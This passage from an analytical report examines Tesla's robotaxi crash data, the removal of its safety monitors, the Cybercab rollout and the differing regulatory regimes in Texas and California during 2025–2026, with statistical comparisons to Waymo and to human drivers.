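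The estimate of one crash per 57,000 miles is too rough to rely on alone. With only 14 crashes, chance alone gives a 95 percent interval of about 34,000 to 105,000 miles per crash. The mileage may also be too low, because it counts paid miles and at least half of the crashes happened with no passengers in the car. If it leaves out the driving between rides, and the cars drove as far empty as with riders, the rate would be one crash per 114,000 miles.

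### Two biases in opposite directions

Reporters compared the figure with several human benchmarks. *By Tesla's own math, it reveals that its robotaxis are 4x worse* (Gioino, 2026) used the minor-collision rate from Tesla's safety report.

| Human drivers | Miles per crash | Tesla's crash rate by comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Police-reported crashes | 500,000 | About 9 times as high |
| Minor collisions, by Tesla's figure | 229,000 | 4 times |
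| Police-reported crashes plus an estimate of the rest | 200,000 | 3.5 times |
| Ride-hail drivers in San Francisco, including unreported contacts | 15,400 | About a quarter |

The first comparison is unfair to Tesla because a robotaxi company must report a scraped curb if no other vehicle was involved, while drivers rarely call the police about one. The last row, from a study Cruise commissioned in 2023, is probably too generous to Tesla, since San Francisco's streets are harder to drive and the study counted lighter contacts than NHTSA now requires companies to report. The results range from nine times as high to a quarter as high almost entirely because the sources define crashes differently.

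Waymo's cars in Austin are a better comparison because they operate in the same city under the same reporting rule. Jang's estimate for them was 10.2 crashes per million miles between June 2025 and April 2026, which was probably too high. Tesla's rate was about 17.5, with an interval of about 10 to 29. That interval barely includes Waymo's estimate, so the gap could be due to chance, but Waymo's cars had no monitor on board.

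The monitors bias the figure in Tesla's favor. If they prevented half the crashes, the cars alone would have crashed every 28,500 miles. Nobody outside Tesla knows the real share. The two interventions described earlier suggest that the monitors had the greatest effect on the worst crashes. A monitor can see a train or a truck ahead and stop in time, but is unlikely to notice that a rear tire is about to touch a curb. Crashes that could kill someone are therefore the most likely to be missing from the record, which includes nearly all the scrapes.

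The cars had no serious crashes in about 800,000 miles, but that is too few miles to tell much about how often such crashes would occur. By the 3/*n* rule, the true rate could be as high as one every 270,000 miles.

### What Tesla withheld until May 2026

For almost a year, nobody outside Tesla and NHTSA could check what had happened in these crashes. Tesla marked every narrative in its reports as confidential business information, while every other operator of automated cars published theirs. Tesla argued that disclosure would harm it financially because competitors could use the reports to judge its progress.

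Tesla also changed the public fields of its crash reports. In December 2025 it revised a July report from property damage to an injury requiring hospital treatment. *Tesla's Robotaxi crashes in Austin from July 2025 to March 2026* (Alvarez, 2026) notes that Tesla also corrected two other reports, which had wrongly mentioned an airbag deployment and a tow. By October 2025 NHTSA had opened an audit of Tesla's reporting after finding crashes that the company had reported several months late (NHTSA, *Information Request ID AQ25002-01*, 2025).

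Tesla released the narratives in mid-May 2026. Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 'Robotaxi' crashes* summarizes all of them, including two from March. Fifteen date from before the end of January, one more than the earlier count because Tesla reported a January crash later. They fall into four groups:

| What happened | Crashes |
|---|---|
| Another road user hit the Tesla while it was stopped or creeping forward | 5 |
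| A reversing car or a dog ran into the moving Tesla's path | 2 |
| The Tesla, driving itself, touched a fixed or parked object | 6 |
| A remote operator drove the Tesla into an object | 2 |

The crash narratives are more favorable to Tesla than its critics might have expected. In about half the crashes, another person or a dog was mainly responsible. The only crash that led to medical treatment happened when an SUV rear-ended a robotaxi that was creeping forward at 2 miles per hour to yield.

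The six contacts with objects are harder to excuse. The cars hit a metal chain across a parking lot entrance, a trailer hitch, a parked tow truck, an electrical pole and two curbs, one after a tire puncture. All six happened at low speed and injured no one. But several involved thin or low objects close to the car, which suggests that the cameras or the software estimate short distances poorly. This weakness would be more serious if the object were a child's leg or a fallen cyclist.

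Every crash narrative mentions a monitor in the car, so none of these crashes happened during the unstaffed tests that Tesla had begun in December (Kothari, 2025, *Tesla Is Finally Letting Robotaxis Drive Solo In Austin*). None of the narratives describes a monitor trying to stop the car. The monitors may have had no time to react, they may not have seen the danger, or they may have tried to stop the car and Tesla left that out.

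Tesla had been giving rides without monitors for almost four months by the time the crash narratives appeared. In June 2026, Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal asked NHTSA why it let Tesla redact crash details and urged it to require companies to report their mileage and fleet size (Senator Markey's office, 2026).

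## Tesla's removal of the monitors, January to December 2026

Tesla first offered the public robotaxi rides without a safety monitor in Austin on January 22, 2026. In mid-March it still ran only one such car at a time, and monitors rode in most of the Austin fleet until the summer. Nearly all the public evidence about how the cars drive without a monitor dates from July or later, too late to support the decision in January.

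### Two forecasts

In October 2025, Elon Musk told investors that he expected Tesla to have no safety drivers in large parts of Austin by the end of the year. In December, Tesla began tests with nobody in the car, but it still put a monitor on every public ride that year.

In early January 2026, Musk wrote that safe unsupervised driving would take roughly 10 billion miles of training data. Tesla removed the first monitors about two weeks later, when it was still short of that figure. Tesla owners had driven 6.4 billion miles with FSD (Supervised) by November 2025 and passed 8.2 billion in early 2026.

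That doesn't make removing the monitors in January reckless. Musk was probably thinking of software that can drive almost anywhere, and a few cars in a familiar part of one city need to handle much less. The figure is also a poor test of readiness, because it measures how much driving the software has learned from, not how well it drives. Tesla's software could still fail often at 10 billion miles, or be good enough for Austin well before then.

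### The announcement in January

Musk announced the first rides on X. Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI work, said that a few unsupervised cars would join the larger monitored fleet and that their share would grow over time. Neither gave a mileage, a crash rate or the standard the cars had met. NHTSA had asked Tesla in May 2025 for its thresholds for driving without supervision, but the public has never seen the answer.

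Outsiders had only the record with monitors on board, which EVXL summarized as 14 crashes in about 800,000 miles. Tesla was still withholding the crash narratives. Dan O'Dowd, founder of the software watchdog The Dawn Project and a longtime critic of Tesla, told Fortune (2026) that the company was "terrified of the public learning how defective its software is". Tesla did not respond to the magazine's request for comment. The narratives released in May were milder than that remark suggests, but in January only Tesla and NHTSA could have known this.

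Tesla kept the risk small. Electrek reported on March 16 that it was running one unsupervised car at a time, in a small section of its Austin service area. The blog Live in the Future assumes that a Tesla robotaxi drives about 200 miles a day, so one car would have covered some 10,600 miles in those eight weeks. At the rate Tesla later used, human drivers would have about 0.03 injury crashes over that distance. Software ten times as dangerous would have about 0.3.

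Tesla first moved monitors to a chase car, according to Dow (2026) in *Tesla announces Robotaxi has driven 1 million unsupervised miles*.

As in Chandler, a start this small needed little prior evidence, but it also produced little new evidence. Tesla's 10,000 miles could not show that 20 or 200 cars would be safe, so the later steps needed separate justification.

### What Texas required

Texas had allowed cars with nobody inside since 2017. The car had to carry a recording device, meet federal requirements and be able to obey traffic law, and its owner had to register and insure it. Companies didn't have to apply for permission, and cities could not add their own rules.

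The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 2807* changed this in 2025 by requiring companies to obtain an authorization from the state's Department of Motor Vehicles. The law took effect on September 1, 2025, but the department had to write the rules and build an application system before it could open applications in April 2026. According to San Saba News' *Texas begins enforcement of commercial automated vehicle requirements*, companies have needed an active authorization since May 28. Tesla had removed its first monitors four months before that requirement began.

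A company now has to certify that each of its vehicles:

- can obey the state's traffic and motor vehicle laws;
- has a recording device;
- uses an automated driving system that complies with federal law;
- can reach a minimal risk condition if the system fails; and
- has a title, registration and insurance.

*Texas Rolls Out Authorization System for Commercial Automated Motor Vehicles* mentions a further certification involving the Texas Department of Public Safety. It concerns the company's plan for how police, firefighters and medics should deal with its vehicles. The Texas Department of Motor Vehicles' *Automated Vehicles Regulatory Program* explains that the requirements apply only to commercial service, so Tesla owners don't need an authorization for their own cars.

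Most of these items come from the 2017 law. The main changes are that somebody has to sign for them and that the state can revoke the authorization. The Office of the Texas Governor, which reviewed the draft rules, called the signature "a minimal burden to applicants". Texas does not ask for test miles, takeovers, crash rates or a safety case, so a company could sign the form with no evidence of safety. This makes the system more like Arizona's written statement than California's permits.

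The state has more influence after a launch. On June 2 the Texas Department of Motor Vehicles opened a public complaint process, which its *Texas Begins Enforcement of Commercial Automated Vehicle Requirements* (2026) describes as a way to report serious safety concerns. Dallas Express reports that the department will investigate incidents that could result in serious injury or death. The new law also introduced an authorization that the department can restrict or revoke if a company's cars endanger the public.

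### From one car to several cities

Tesla expanded the unsupervised service slowly until June and then very quickly.

| Date in 2026 | Service without monitors | Miles to date, according to Tesla |
|---|---|---|
| January 22 | First public rides in Austin, in a few cars | Not published |
| Mid-March | One car at a time, in a small part of Austin | Not published |
| June | A larger part of Austin, with about 20 cars | Not published |
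| July 22 | Six cities in two states | 380,000 |
| September 3 | First public rides in the Cybercab, in Austin | 1 million |
| October 18 | Seven cities | 3.1 million |
| December 2 | Cybercabs in Austin and Dallas, Model Ys in more places | 10 million "autonomous" miles, perhaps counted differently |

After Austin, Tesla expanded first to Dallas and Houston. *Tesla Robotaxi Austin Safety Record*, a post by BASENOR, a seller of Tesla accessories, describes the service in those two cities as unsupervised. By July Tesla had also begun operating in Florida.

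Monitors disappeared from view in Austin during August. *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised* (Bonk, 2026) reported on August 20 that the whole Austin fleet seemed to be running without them. The report came nearly eight months after the date Musk had given investors.

Tesla came somewhat closer to its plan for expanding to other cities. Its executives had said they wanted to add seven areas in 2026, according to Fortune (2026). By October the company had seven areas in total, so it had added at most six.

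Tesla's service outside Austin was still limited. *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo* (Lambert, 2026) reports that Tesla's cars drove 558,000 miles without a monitor in the week ending October 18, including 438,000 in Austin. All the other cities combined accounted for the remaining 120,000. Tesla's overall record therefore comes mostly from Austin, where it had trained the software on local streets, and is weaker evidence about Houston or Tampa.

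Musk saw the October figures as a victory, writing that the race in Austin "was never a real contest". Tesla's weekly mileage there was slightly higher than Waymo's average of 406,000, but the Waymo figure was from April through June, because Waymo publishes its mileage about three months after each quarter ends. Across all its cities, Waymo drove 3.9 million miles a week in that quarter, seven times as many as Tesla in its best week. At that pace, Waymo would match Tesla's entire unsupervised mileage through October 18 in less than six days.

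### A car without a steering wheel

On September 3, Tesla began carrying the public in the Cybercab, a two-seat car with no steering wheel or pedals. An employee can get into a stuck Model Y and drive it away, but a Cybercab has no ordinary controls. Tesla therefore can't go back to using a safety driver if the software performs poorly, and would have to take the cars off the road or replace them.

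Tesla at first limited where and when the Cybercab could operate. In *Tesla Cybercab turns 10-minute Austin trip into 70-minute detour*, Lambert (2026) relays a rider's complaint that the car took the long way because it still couldn't use highways. The Cybercab also stopped running at 11 p.m. Loynds (2026) reports in *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* that Tesla has since dropped the curfew and offers robotaxi rides around the clock in all its cities. Both limits were sensible for a new vehicle, although Tesla lifted the curfew within about two months.

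The Cybercab's lack of a steering wheel also raised the question of whether it meets federal standards. US carmakers certify their own vehicles, and NHTSA checks afterwards. *Tesla Officially Launches Cybercab And Is Immediately Hit With NHTSA Safety Probe* (DaSilva, 2026) reports that Tesla considers the car exempt from the rules on manual controls, and that NHTSA wasn't convinced. The day after the launch, the agency announced that it was in contact with Tesla and evaluating the rollout (Stanciuc, 2026, *US safety regulator says it is evaluating Tesla’s Cybercab rollout*). It planned to examine the process and data behind Tesla's certification (Holt, 2026, *Tesla's Cybercab is under federal investigation almost immediately after hitting the streets*).

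The review could cause Tesla serious trouble if NHTSA decides that the Cybercab needs an exemption. It is unlikely to reveal much about how well the Cybercab drives, because a car could meet every federal standard and still run red lights.

### "Zero notable incidents"

Tesla made its first substantial claim about the unsupervised cars on an investor call on July 22. Elluswamy said they had driven 380,000 miles with "zero notable incidents" and stressed that they had done so using only cameras (Compton, 2026).

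Dow objected that government documents listed at least 17 incidents as of May. Those documents, the crash narratives Tesla released that month, don't support the objection because they describe crashes that happened while Tesla still had monitors on board. Later federal data are better evidence. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026) counts nine driverless crashes from May through July, three each month. One or two may have happened after the call, but several must have happened before it.

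Whether the claim is true depends on what Elluswamy meant by "notable", which he didn't define. If he meant a crash that hurt somebody, the claim may well be true, but it would prove little. Human drivers would have had only about one injury crash in 380,000 miles, so a fleet no safer than they are would have had none about a third of the time.

In July, the blog Live in the Future calculated that Tesla needed about 1.08 million miles without an injury crash to show, at the usual 95 percent confidence level, that its rate was below a human benchmark of 2.78 injury crashes per million miles. This is the 3/*n* rule solved for *n*. The blog expected Tesla to reach that distance in November, assuming roughly 50 cars. It also warned that a single injury crash "resets the clock", which is too strict. The miles already driven would still count, and the required total would rise to about 1.7 million.

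Tesla grew faster than predicted in the blog. *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million* (James, 2026) reports that the company announced at the Cybercab event on September 3 that its fleet had driven one million unsupervised miles. The fleet had driven 620,000 of them in the six weeks since the investor call.

### The first safety report

On October 22, Tesla published its first safety report on the robotaxis, summarized in DoNews' *特斯拉发布无人驾驶网约车首份安全报告* (2026), a short Chinese news item. Through October 18, the cars had driven 4.99 million kilometers (3.1 million miles). Tesla reported no injuries, no airbag deployments and no collisions with pedestrians or cyclists. It estimated from police data that human drivers would have had nine crashes with injuries and four with airbag deployments over the same distance.

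The report is an improvement on what Tesla had published before. In its November 2025 report on owners' cars, Tesla used airbag deployments and declined to publish injury rates, as O'Kane noted. The robotaxi report covers unsupervised cars, includes injuries, and comes out weekly, whereas Waymo updates its figures quarterly.

DoNews lists California among the states covered by the 3.1 million-mile total, although Tesla has no permission to carry passengers without a driver there. Including cars with drivers would overstate the unsupervised record, but the mileage suggests that the total excludes them. Motorhead puts the driverless total at nearly 2 million miles through September. At about half a million miles a week, the first 18 days of October would add a little over a million, which accounts for the full 3.1 million without any miles from California.

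Tesla's human benchmark also looks reasonable. Nine injury crashes in 3.1 million miles is 2.9 per million. Waymo's benchmark for its own cities is 3.77 per million when corrected for crashes not reported to the police, and about 2.56 without the correction. Tesla's figure lies between the two, so Tesla does not seem to have overstated how often human drivers have injury crashes.

The comparison depends partly on whether Tesla applied such a correction. In its method for FSD (Supervised), Tesla lists unreported injury crashes as a possible source of error, citing the same NHTSA estimate that Waymo uses. If the nine crashes already include unreported ones, the figure for police-reported crashes alone would be about six; if they don't, the full figure would be about 13. A fair comparison needs the same rule for robotaxis and human drivers, and a robotaxi company usually learns of minor injuries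 that two private drivers might settle between themselves.

### What zero injuries can show

At 2.9 injury crashes per million miles, human drivers would average about 1.1 such crashes over 380,000 miles. Their chance of having none is 33 percent, by the Poisson formula used in the Waymo comparison. The last column repeats the calculation for a fleet with 82 percent fewer injury crashes than human drivers, the same reduction Waymo's fleet shows against its benchmark.

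| Date in 2026 | Unsupervised miles | Injury crashes expected of human drivers | Chance of none at the human rate | Chance of none at a rate 82 percent lower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 22 | 380,000 | 1.1 | 33 percent | 82 percent |
| September 3 | 1 million | 2.9 | 5 percent | 59 percent |
| October 18 | 3.1 million | 9 | 0.01 percent | 20 percent |

If Tesla's count is right, the record through October makes it almost certain that its unsupervised cars injure people less often than average human drivers do on comparable roads. Even with the lower estimate of six expected injury crashes, the chance of none would be only about 0.2 percent. Airbag crashes are weaker evidence for this, since with four expected, the chance of none would be 2 percent.

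This evidence is much better than Tesla's critics predicted at the start of the year. It deserves more weight than the billions of miles that owners have driven, because the robotaxis had nobody on board to prevent a crash.

Tesla's record of no injury crashes doesn't show whether Tesla or Waymo is safer. A fleet with Waymo's advantage over human drivers would also have had a one-in-five chance of no injury crashes over this distance. At 95 percent confidence, Tesla's true injury crash rate could be anything up to a third of the human rate, a reduction of 67 percent or more. Waymo's 82 percent reduction falls within that range. Tesla would need about 5.7 million miles without an injury crash before it could claim to be better. Even that claim would assume equally difficult driving, and through October Tesla's cars stopped running at midnight while Waymo's continued.

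The record also provides little evidence about severe crashes. Waymo's average benchmark for human drivers is about 0.2 serious-injury crashes per million miles, so they would be expected to have 0.65 such crashes over Tesla's distance. About half the time, they would have none over that distance.

### Was it really zero?

Federal crash data seem to contradict the claim of no injuries. Motorhead, a newsletter whose author is critical of Tesla, found that someone needed hospital treatment after a driverless crash in August or September. Tesla's report covers both months.

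Tesla may have excluded the crash under its own definition, for instance because it attributed the injury to another cause. Or one of the two counts may be wrong, as Tesla has corrected its crash reports before.

The discrepancy damages Tesla's credibility more than it weakens the statistical evidence. Human drivers would have had nine injury crashes where Tesla had one, and the chance of having one or fewer at the human rate is still only 0.12 percent. Luck would be a reasonable explanation only if Tesla had missed about four injury crashes. That seems unlikely because Tesla must report such crashes to NHTSA, although it has reported some crashes late.

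### Crashes without a monitor

Most of the crashes in the federal data caused no injuries. Motorhead counts 43 robotaxi crashes from July 2025 through September 2026, 19 with a monitor on board and 24 driverless. There were three driverless crashes a month from May through July, nine in August and six in September. In three crashes since January, a remote operator was driving.

Tesla's mileage figures suggest that mileage has grown faster than crashes, although Motorhead argues the opposite. The cars had driven 380,000 miles by July 22, so they had driven perhaps 450,000 by the end of that month.

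| Period in 2026 | Driverless crashes | Estimated miles | Crashes per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 22 to July 31 | 9 | 450,000 | 20 |
| August and September | 15 | 1.5 million | 10 |
| Total | 24 | 2 million | 12 |

On these numbers, the rate fell by about half. With so few crashes, chance could explain the fall, and Tesla may still report more crashes for September. But the data don't support the claim that the cars became more dangerous as the fleet grew. August had as many crashes as the previous three months together, but September had fewer over roughly twice the distance.

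Tesla reported about 17.5 crashes per million miles with monitors on board, through mid-January, and has reported 12 per million miles without them. If monitors prevented many crashes, removing them should have raised the rate.

Several things could explain this. The software has improved since 2025. The older estimate counts only paid miles, which makes its rate look too high if the newer total includes empty driving between rides. Monitors probably prevented mainly the rarer, more severe crashes, and 2 million miles is too few for many of those to occur.

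Waymo's cars in Austin are a closer comparison for Tesla's robotaxis than the human drivers in Motorhead's title. Jang estimated that Waymo's cars there had about 10 crashes per million miles, which is probably too high. The 95 percent interval for Tesla's driverless cars is about 8 to 18. Tesla's cars may therefore have minor crashes somewhat more often than Waymo's, but there is too little evidence to say how much more often.

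One of the minor crashes drew wide attention. TechRadar's *Tesla’s Robotaxi gets caught crashing through bollards* reports that a robotaxi drove through a row of bollards in August, just before the Cybercab launch. Bollards are low and narrow, like several of the objects Tesla's cars hit in 2025, so the cars may still have trouble with such shapes.

### The eight Cybercab crashes

Federal data released on November 16 listed eight Cybercab crashes, only four of which involved driverless cars. The other four involved Cybercabs that Tesla had fitted with a steering wheel and pedals for testing, with an employee at the controls. Many headlines wrongly attributed all eight crashes to the new driverless service.

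| | Driverless service | Tests with a driver |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes | 4 | 4 |
| Places | Austin | Austin, Lehi (Utah), the Philadelphia area and Tampa |
| Highest reported speed | About 5 mph | 53 mph |
| Narrative of the crash | Public | Withheld |

The driverless crashes were minor. Loynds describes a Cybercab that hit a pothole at 5 miles per hour, one that another car struck in a parking lot, one that another vehicle rear-ended in traffic, and one that crossed a sidewalk and drove off the curb at 3 miles per hour. Other drivers seem to have caused the second and third crashes. The sidewalk crash is the most worrying, because a sidewalk is where a robotaxi is most likely to encounter a pedestrian.

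Accounts of the injuries differ. AutoPro's *Taxi tự lái Cybercab của Tesla đâm va 8 lần* (2026) reports that none of the four driverless crashes hurt anyone, and Webtekno's *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi* says both crashes with injuries happened during test runs. Loynds mentions a 5 mile per hour crash in Austin that caused a minor injury and involved a hospital. Tesla had both test and driverless Cybercabs in Austin, so the car in that crash could have been either.

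The most serious crash, a collision with a passenger car at 53 miles per hour, happened during testing. This single crash is not enough to support AutoPro's conclusion that high speeds remain the greatest technical obstacle for Tesla's program. Because the crash narrative is withheld, nobody outside Tesla and NHTSA can tell whether the software, the test driver or the other car was at fault.

A Cybercab lost its entire driver-side door panel in a crash in Philadelphia. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla Cybercab loses its entire door panel in a Philadelphia crash*, notes that the cause is unknown and that Tesla has no permit to run robotaxis in the city.

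Tesla has published narratives of its robotaxi crashes since May, so its silence about the test cars makes it less open than it had been. Outsiders could learn the most about the service's next extension, to faster roads, from the test cars' crashes. According to AutoPro, the test drivers were using driver-assistance software. If Tesla reports these cars as Level 2, the higher reporting thresholds apply, and the test drivers may have had minor crashes that the public will never hear about.

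Nobody can calculate a crash rate for the Cybercab yet, because its mileage isn't public. Four minor crashes in about two months would be a poor record for a handful of cars and a good one for several hundred.

### A ride that left no record

In his newspaper column in November, the British broadcaster Jeremy Clarkson described booking two Cybercabs in Texas. The first stopped around the corner from him and did not move again. According to Potter, in *Jeremy Clarkson Exposes Alarming Flaws During Tesla Cybercab Ride*, the second ran red lights, braked hard for obstacles that weren't there and drove past his destination, and Clarkson wrote that he could not make it stop.

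Clarkson's story is a single account from an entertainer, so it can't show how often such incidents happen. It is plausible, though, because the robotaxis use a version of FSD, which NHTSA was already investigating for red-light violations.

A car that runs a red light without hitting anything doesn't appear in the federal crash data or in the published totals in Tesla's safety report. Before 2026, a monitor could have stopped the car and reported the error afterwards. Such incidents have some legal weight in Texas because Tesla has certified that its cars can obey traffic law, and a rider can now complain to the Department of Motor Vehicles. To judge the complaint, the state would need to know how many red lights Tesla's cars handle correctly, which Tesla doesn't have to disclose.

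### Ten million "autonomous" miles

On December 2, Tesla announced that its Model Y and Cybercab robotaxis had together driven more than 10 million autonomous miles. Kothari points out in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* that Tesla didn't explain the term "autonomous miles". The total may include rides with monitors or tests on public roads before paid service began.

The earlier figures allow a rough check. Tesla had 3.1 million unsupervised miles on October 18. To reach 10 million unsupervised miles by December 2, the cars would have had to average almost 1.1 million a week, about twice their best week up to then. This is possible, since growth of about 18 percent a week would have been enough and Tesla's weekly mileage in Austin had just grown by 30 percent in seven days. Robotaxi Tracker, a site that relies partly on volunteers, now counts more than 1,300 cars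 in the fleet.

An employee may have been on board for a few million of the miles. Ten million unsupervised miles with no more than one or two injury crashes would be enough to start a serious comparison with Waymo, since human drivers would have had about 29 over the same distance. Counting miles with a monitor or a driver would make the record look stronger than it is.

Tesla already publishes the unsupervised mileage every week, so it could clear this up with one sentence. Meanwhile, it has extended the Austin service to the northern suburbs of Round Rock and Cedar Park, and plans to start Cybercab rides in Miami on December 10.

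## Tesla in California, 2025–2026

In the San Francisco Bay Area, Tesla still has an employee in the driver's seat on every ride. It opened its service there in July 2025, a month after Austin, with closely related software. Since then it has taken its employees out of the cars in Texas and Florida, but California requires a company to obtain permits and report test miles before removing the driver. As of February 2026, Tesla hadn't applied for those permits.

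### A car service with drivers

Tesla markets the Bay Area service under its Robotaxi brand. Reuters' *Musk touts California robotaxis but Tesla does nothing to get permits* (2026) described it as a chauffeur service whose drivers use FSD (Supervised). In a filing with the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), Tesla wrote that it lacked the permits for autonomous rides and that a safety driver sat in the driver's seat on every trip.

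The service runs under a charter-party carrier permit, which lets Tesla charge fares. EVXL's *Tesla’s California “Robotaxi” Is a Limo Service, State Regulator Confirms* (2026) compares the permit to that of any limousine company. Tesla has also been able to serve airports as an ordinary car service, first San José and then, in July 2026, San Francisco. The Autonomy Economy's *100% of California's Paid Robotaxi Rides Belong to Waymo* (2026) points out that Tesla had obtained a limousine permit at the San Francisco airport, although a local television station announced that Tesla's "Robotaxi service" now went there.

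Unlike the monitors in Austin, Tesla's drivers in California have full control of the car. Tesla could not have copied its Austin launch in California without a driverless testing permit. The state's 2026 rules, in the California DMV's *Order to Adopt*, require a test driver to sit in the driver's seat, so a car with an employee only in the passenger seat counts as driverless.

### Why the state treats it as human driving

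California's rules for autonomous vehicles start at Level 3, which covers cars that can drive without a person controlling or monitoring them. FSD (Supervised) is Level 2, so legally the employee is driving. Pat Tsen, the CPUC's deputy executive director, said in March 2026 that Tesla "is not operating an autonomous vehicle service" in the state.

The DMV could still argue that the Bay Area cars are prototypes of a driverless system. The definition in the 2026 rules also covers cars designed with the goal of reaching Level 3 or higher, and having someone on board to monitor a test car doesn't change its status. Musk has said for years that he wants to remove the driver, and Tesla reports its Austin cars to federal regulators as automated. The DMV may consider other agencies' reports, and even press coverage, when it classifies a car.

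The cars in Tesla's California service run software that any Tesla owner can use. Electrek's *Tesla lobbies CA to keep Robotaxi data hidden as Waymo pushes transparency* (2025) called the service functionally the same as an Uber whose driver turns on FSD. If the state classified Tesla's cars as autonomous, it would have to explain why it didn't classify an Uber or Lyft driver's Tesla the same way.

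Tesla and Lyft have both urged the CPUC to keep Level 2 cars out of its autonomous vehicle programs. In its February 2026 comments, Tesla said it did not oppose "reasonable regulations" for such cars if the CPUC considered them separately. The CPUC was still working on its new rules in September, when Commissioner Matthew Baker issued a proposed decision.

The state's reading is defensible, but it lets a company carry paying passengers while developing a driverless car without telling California how often its drivers take over. Federal reporting doesn't make up for this, because it exempts Level 2 crashes that cause only property damage.

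### Tesla's permits

| Permit | Tesla's status | Date of the record |
|---|---|---|
| Charter-party carrier (CPUC) | Held | 2026 |
| Testing with a driver (DMV) | Held | March 2025 and October 23, 2026 |
| Driverless testing (DMV) | Not held | November 5, 2026 |
| Deployment (DMV) | Not held | November 5, 2026 |
| Autonomous passenger service (CPUC) | Not held | August and December 2026 |

The DMV entries come from the agency's own list, *Autonomous Vehicle Testing Permit Holders* (California DMV, 2025), and its later version (California DMV, 2026). EVXL and The Autonomy Economy both wrote that Tesla had no DMV testing permit, but the lists show that it has the entry-level one, as do 25 other companies. The latest entry for the CPUC's passenger permits is less well supported because it rests on an AI-written article, Sina Finance's *特斯拉没进加州自动驾驶许可名单，还能跑机场吗？* (2026). It is consistent with the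 DMV's lists, though, since a company needs a DMV driverless permit before the CPUC will let it carry passengers without a driver.

A DMV spokesperson told Reuters in February that Tesla had not applied for any further permits. The lists include only granted permits, so Tesla may have applied since then. As of November 5, Tesla could not legally test a car in California with nobody in the driver's seat.

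### 562 miles

Tesla reported no autonomous test miles in California in 2025, for the sixth year in a row. It has reported 562 miles in total since 2016. Waymo reported more than 13 million test miles and obtained seven approvals between 2014 and 2023, when it was first allowed to charge for driverless rides. The DMV published the 2025 figures in February 2026, so Tesla's figure for 2026 may not appear until early 2027.

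Tesla has zero reported miles, but California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026) explains that the reports leave out simulation, driving in other states and any system below Level 3. They therefore exclude all of Tesla's work in Austin and every trip its Bay Area drivers make with FSD (Supervised). The figure shows that Tesla has not used California's testing program, but it doesn't measure how well its cars drive.

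The same car, with the same employee at the wheel, could count as either of two things in California:

| | Level 2 car in a charter service | Autonomous test car with a driver |
|---|---|---|
| Can Tesla charge passengers? | Yes | No |
| Do the miles count toward a driverless testing permit? | No | Yes |
| What must Tesla report to the state about the driving? | Nothing under the autonomous vehicle rules | Miles, system failures, crashes and hard braking |

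Tesla has chosen the arrangement that brings in fares and requires no reports. This makes sense for most of the fleet, but it doesn't explain why Tesla has logged no test miles. Ten cars each driving 200 miles a day could complete the required 50,000 supervised miles in 25 days while the rest of the fleet carried paying passengers.

Tesla may have wanted to keep its failures private, since it withheld its Austin crash narratives for almost a year. It had also complained to the DMV about "overly burdensome reporting requirements" and questioned the need for minimum mileage and for testing on California's roads, so it may have hoped for easier rules. Or it may have put Austin first. The public record doesn't show which was the main reason.

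### What the December 2025 blackout showed

Tesla told the CPUC that its cars had completed every trip without interruption on the day of the San Francisco power outage, and credited the software's training. FSD (Supervised) treats a dead traffic light as a four-way stop.

In February, Tesla cited the blackout as proof that its layers of human supervision were more reliable than Waymo's driverless system, according to Electrek. That is a reasonable argument for keeping drivers but gives little support for removing them. If the car hesitates at a dark intersection, the driver can take over, and the trip still counts as completed. To show that the software had handled the blackout without help, Tesla would have to publish how often its drivers took over that evening.

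### The California miles in Tesla's safety report

An AI-generated DoNews item lists California among the states covered by Tesla's October 2026 report, but the report's mileage probably includes none from California. The item doesn't say what kind of miles they were, while Lambert describes them as driven with no safety monitor aboard. Tesla may have included the Bay Area in a list of places it serves, and the AI summary may have turned that into a list of places where Tesla drove unsupervised.

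Kothari could not rule out that the 10 million "autonomous" miles Tesla announced on December 2 include supervised driving. If they do, the Bay Area service is an obvious source of the supervised miles.

### Did the rules hold back an unproven car?

When the Bay Area service opened, Tesla had little public evidence that its cars could drive safely without anyone at the wheel, only its owners' supervised miles and a few weeks of driving in Austin with monitors. Later crash reports from Austin lacked narratives until May 2026, and the unsupervised mileage Tesla announced in July 2026 was still too low to show an advantage over human drivers.

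For at least the first year, California had good reason to want a person at the wheel. San Francisco is also harder to drive in than most of Tesla's service areas. By Waymo's benchmark, human drivers there have more than twice as many injury crashes per mile as Tesla assumed for human drivers in its report. A good record in Austin would have been a reason to start tests in San Francisco, but not to skip them.

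Yet the state's requirements were not the main obstacle that year. California had no minimum mileage for driverless testing until April 2026, so Tesla could have applied at any time during its first nine months in the Bay Area, and apparently did not. In October 2024, Musk told investors that California's process was long but that he would be "shocked" if Tesla did not get approval the following year. A year later he gave a different reason for moving slowly into new markets, saying that Tesla was "paranoid about safety".

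Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who has consulted for the California DMV, told Reuters that "regulators are ready, and they [Tesla] are not". His claim about regulators is well supported, but the mileage reports don't prove that Tesla is unready, because a company with a capable car could also choose not to test it in California.

### Did they delay a safe one?

The case against California's rules grew stronger during 2026. By October, Tesla's unsupervised cars in Texas had far fewer known injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance. Some riders in San José might reasonably ask why Tesla can't offer them rides without a driver too.

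On August 20, the transportation authority in Nevada, which also requires permits, unanimously approved Tesla, Waymo and Aviari for paid driverless rides in and around Las Vegas. According to the Nevada Department of Business & Industry's *Nevada Transportation Authority Approves Autonomous Vehicle Network Applications* (2026), Tesla may run up to 5,000 cars in its first year, and the others 1,000 each. Tesla had driven fewer than a million unsupervised miles at the time. Its application in Nevada shows that Tesla will seek permits when it wants to enter a market, which makes its inaction in California look more like a choice.

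California's rules also treat cars and trucks differently. A company testing heavy trucks needs 500,000 miles with a driver before it can apply for driverless testing, and it may drive up to 400,000 of them in other states if it gives California the same reports. A robotaxi company gets no credit for out-of-state miles. If Texas miles count for a truck, they should count for something for a Model Y. In practice the difference hardly disadvantages Tesla, because a truck company must still drive 100,000 miles in California, twice the robotaxi minimum.

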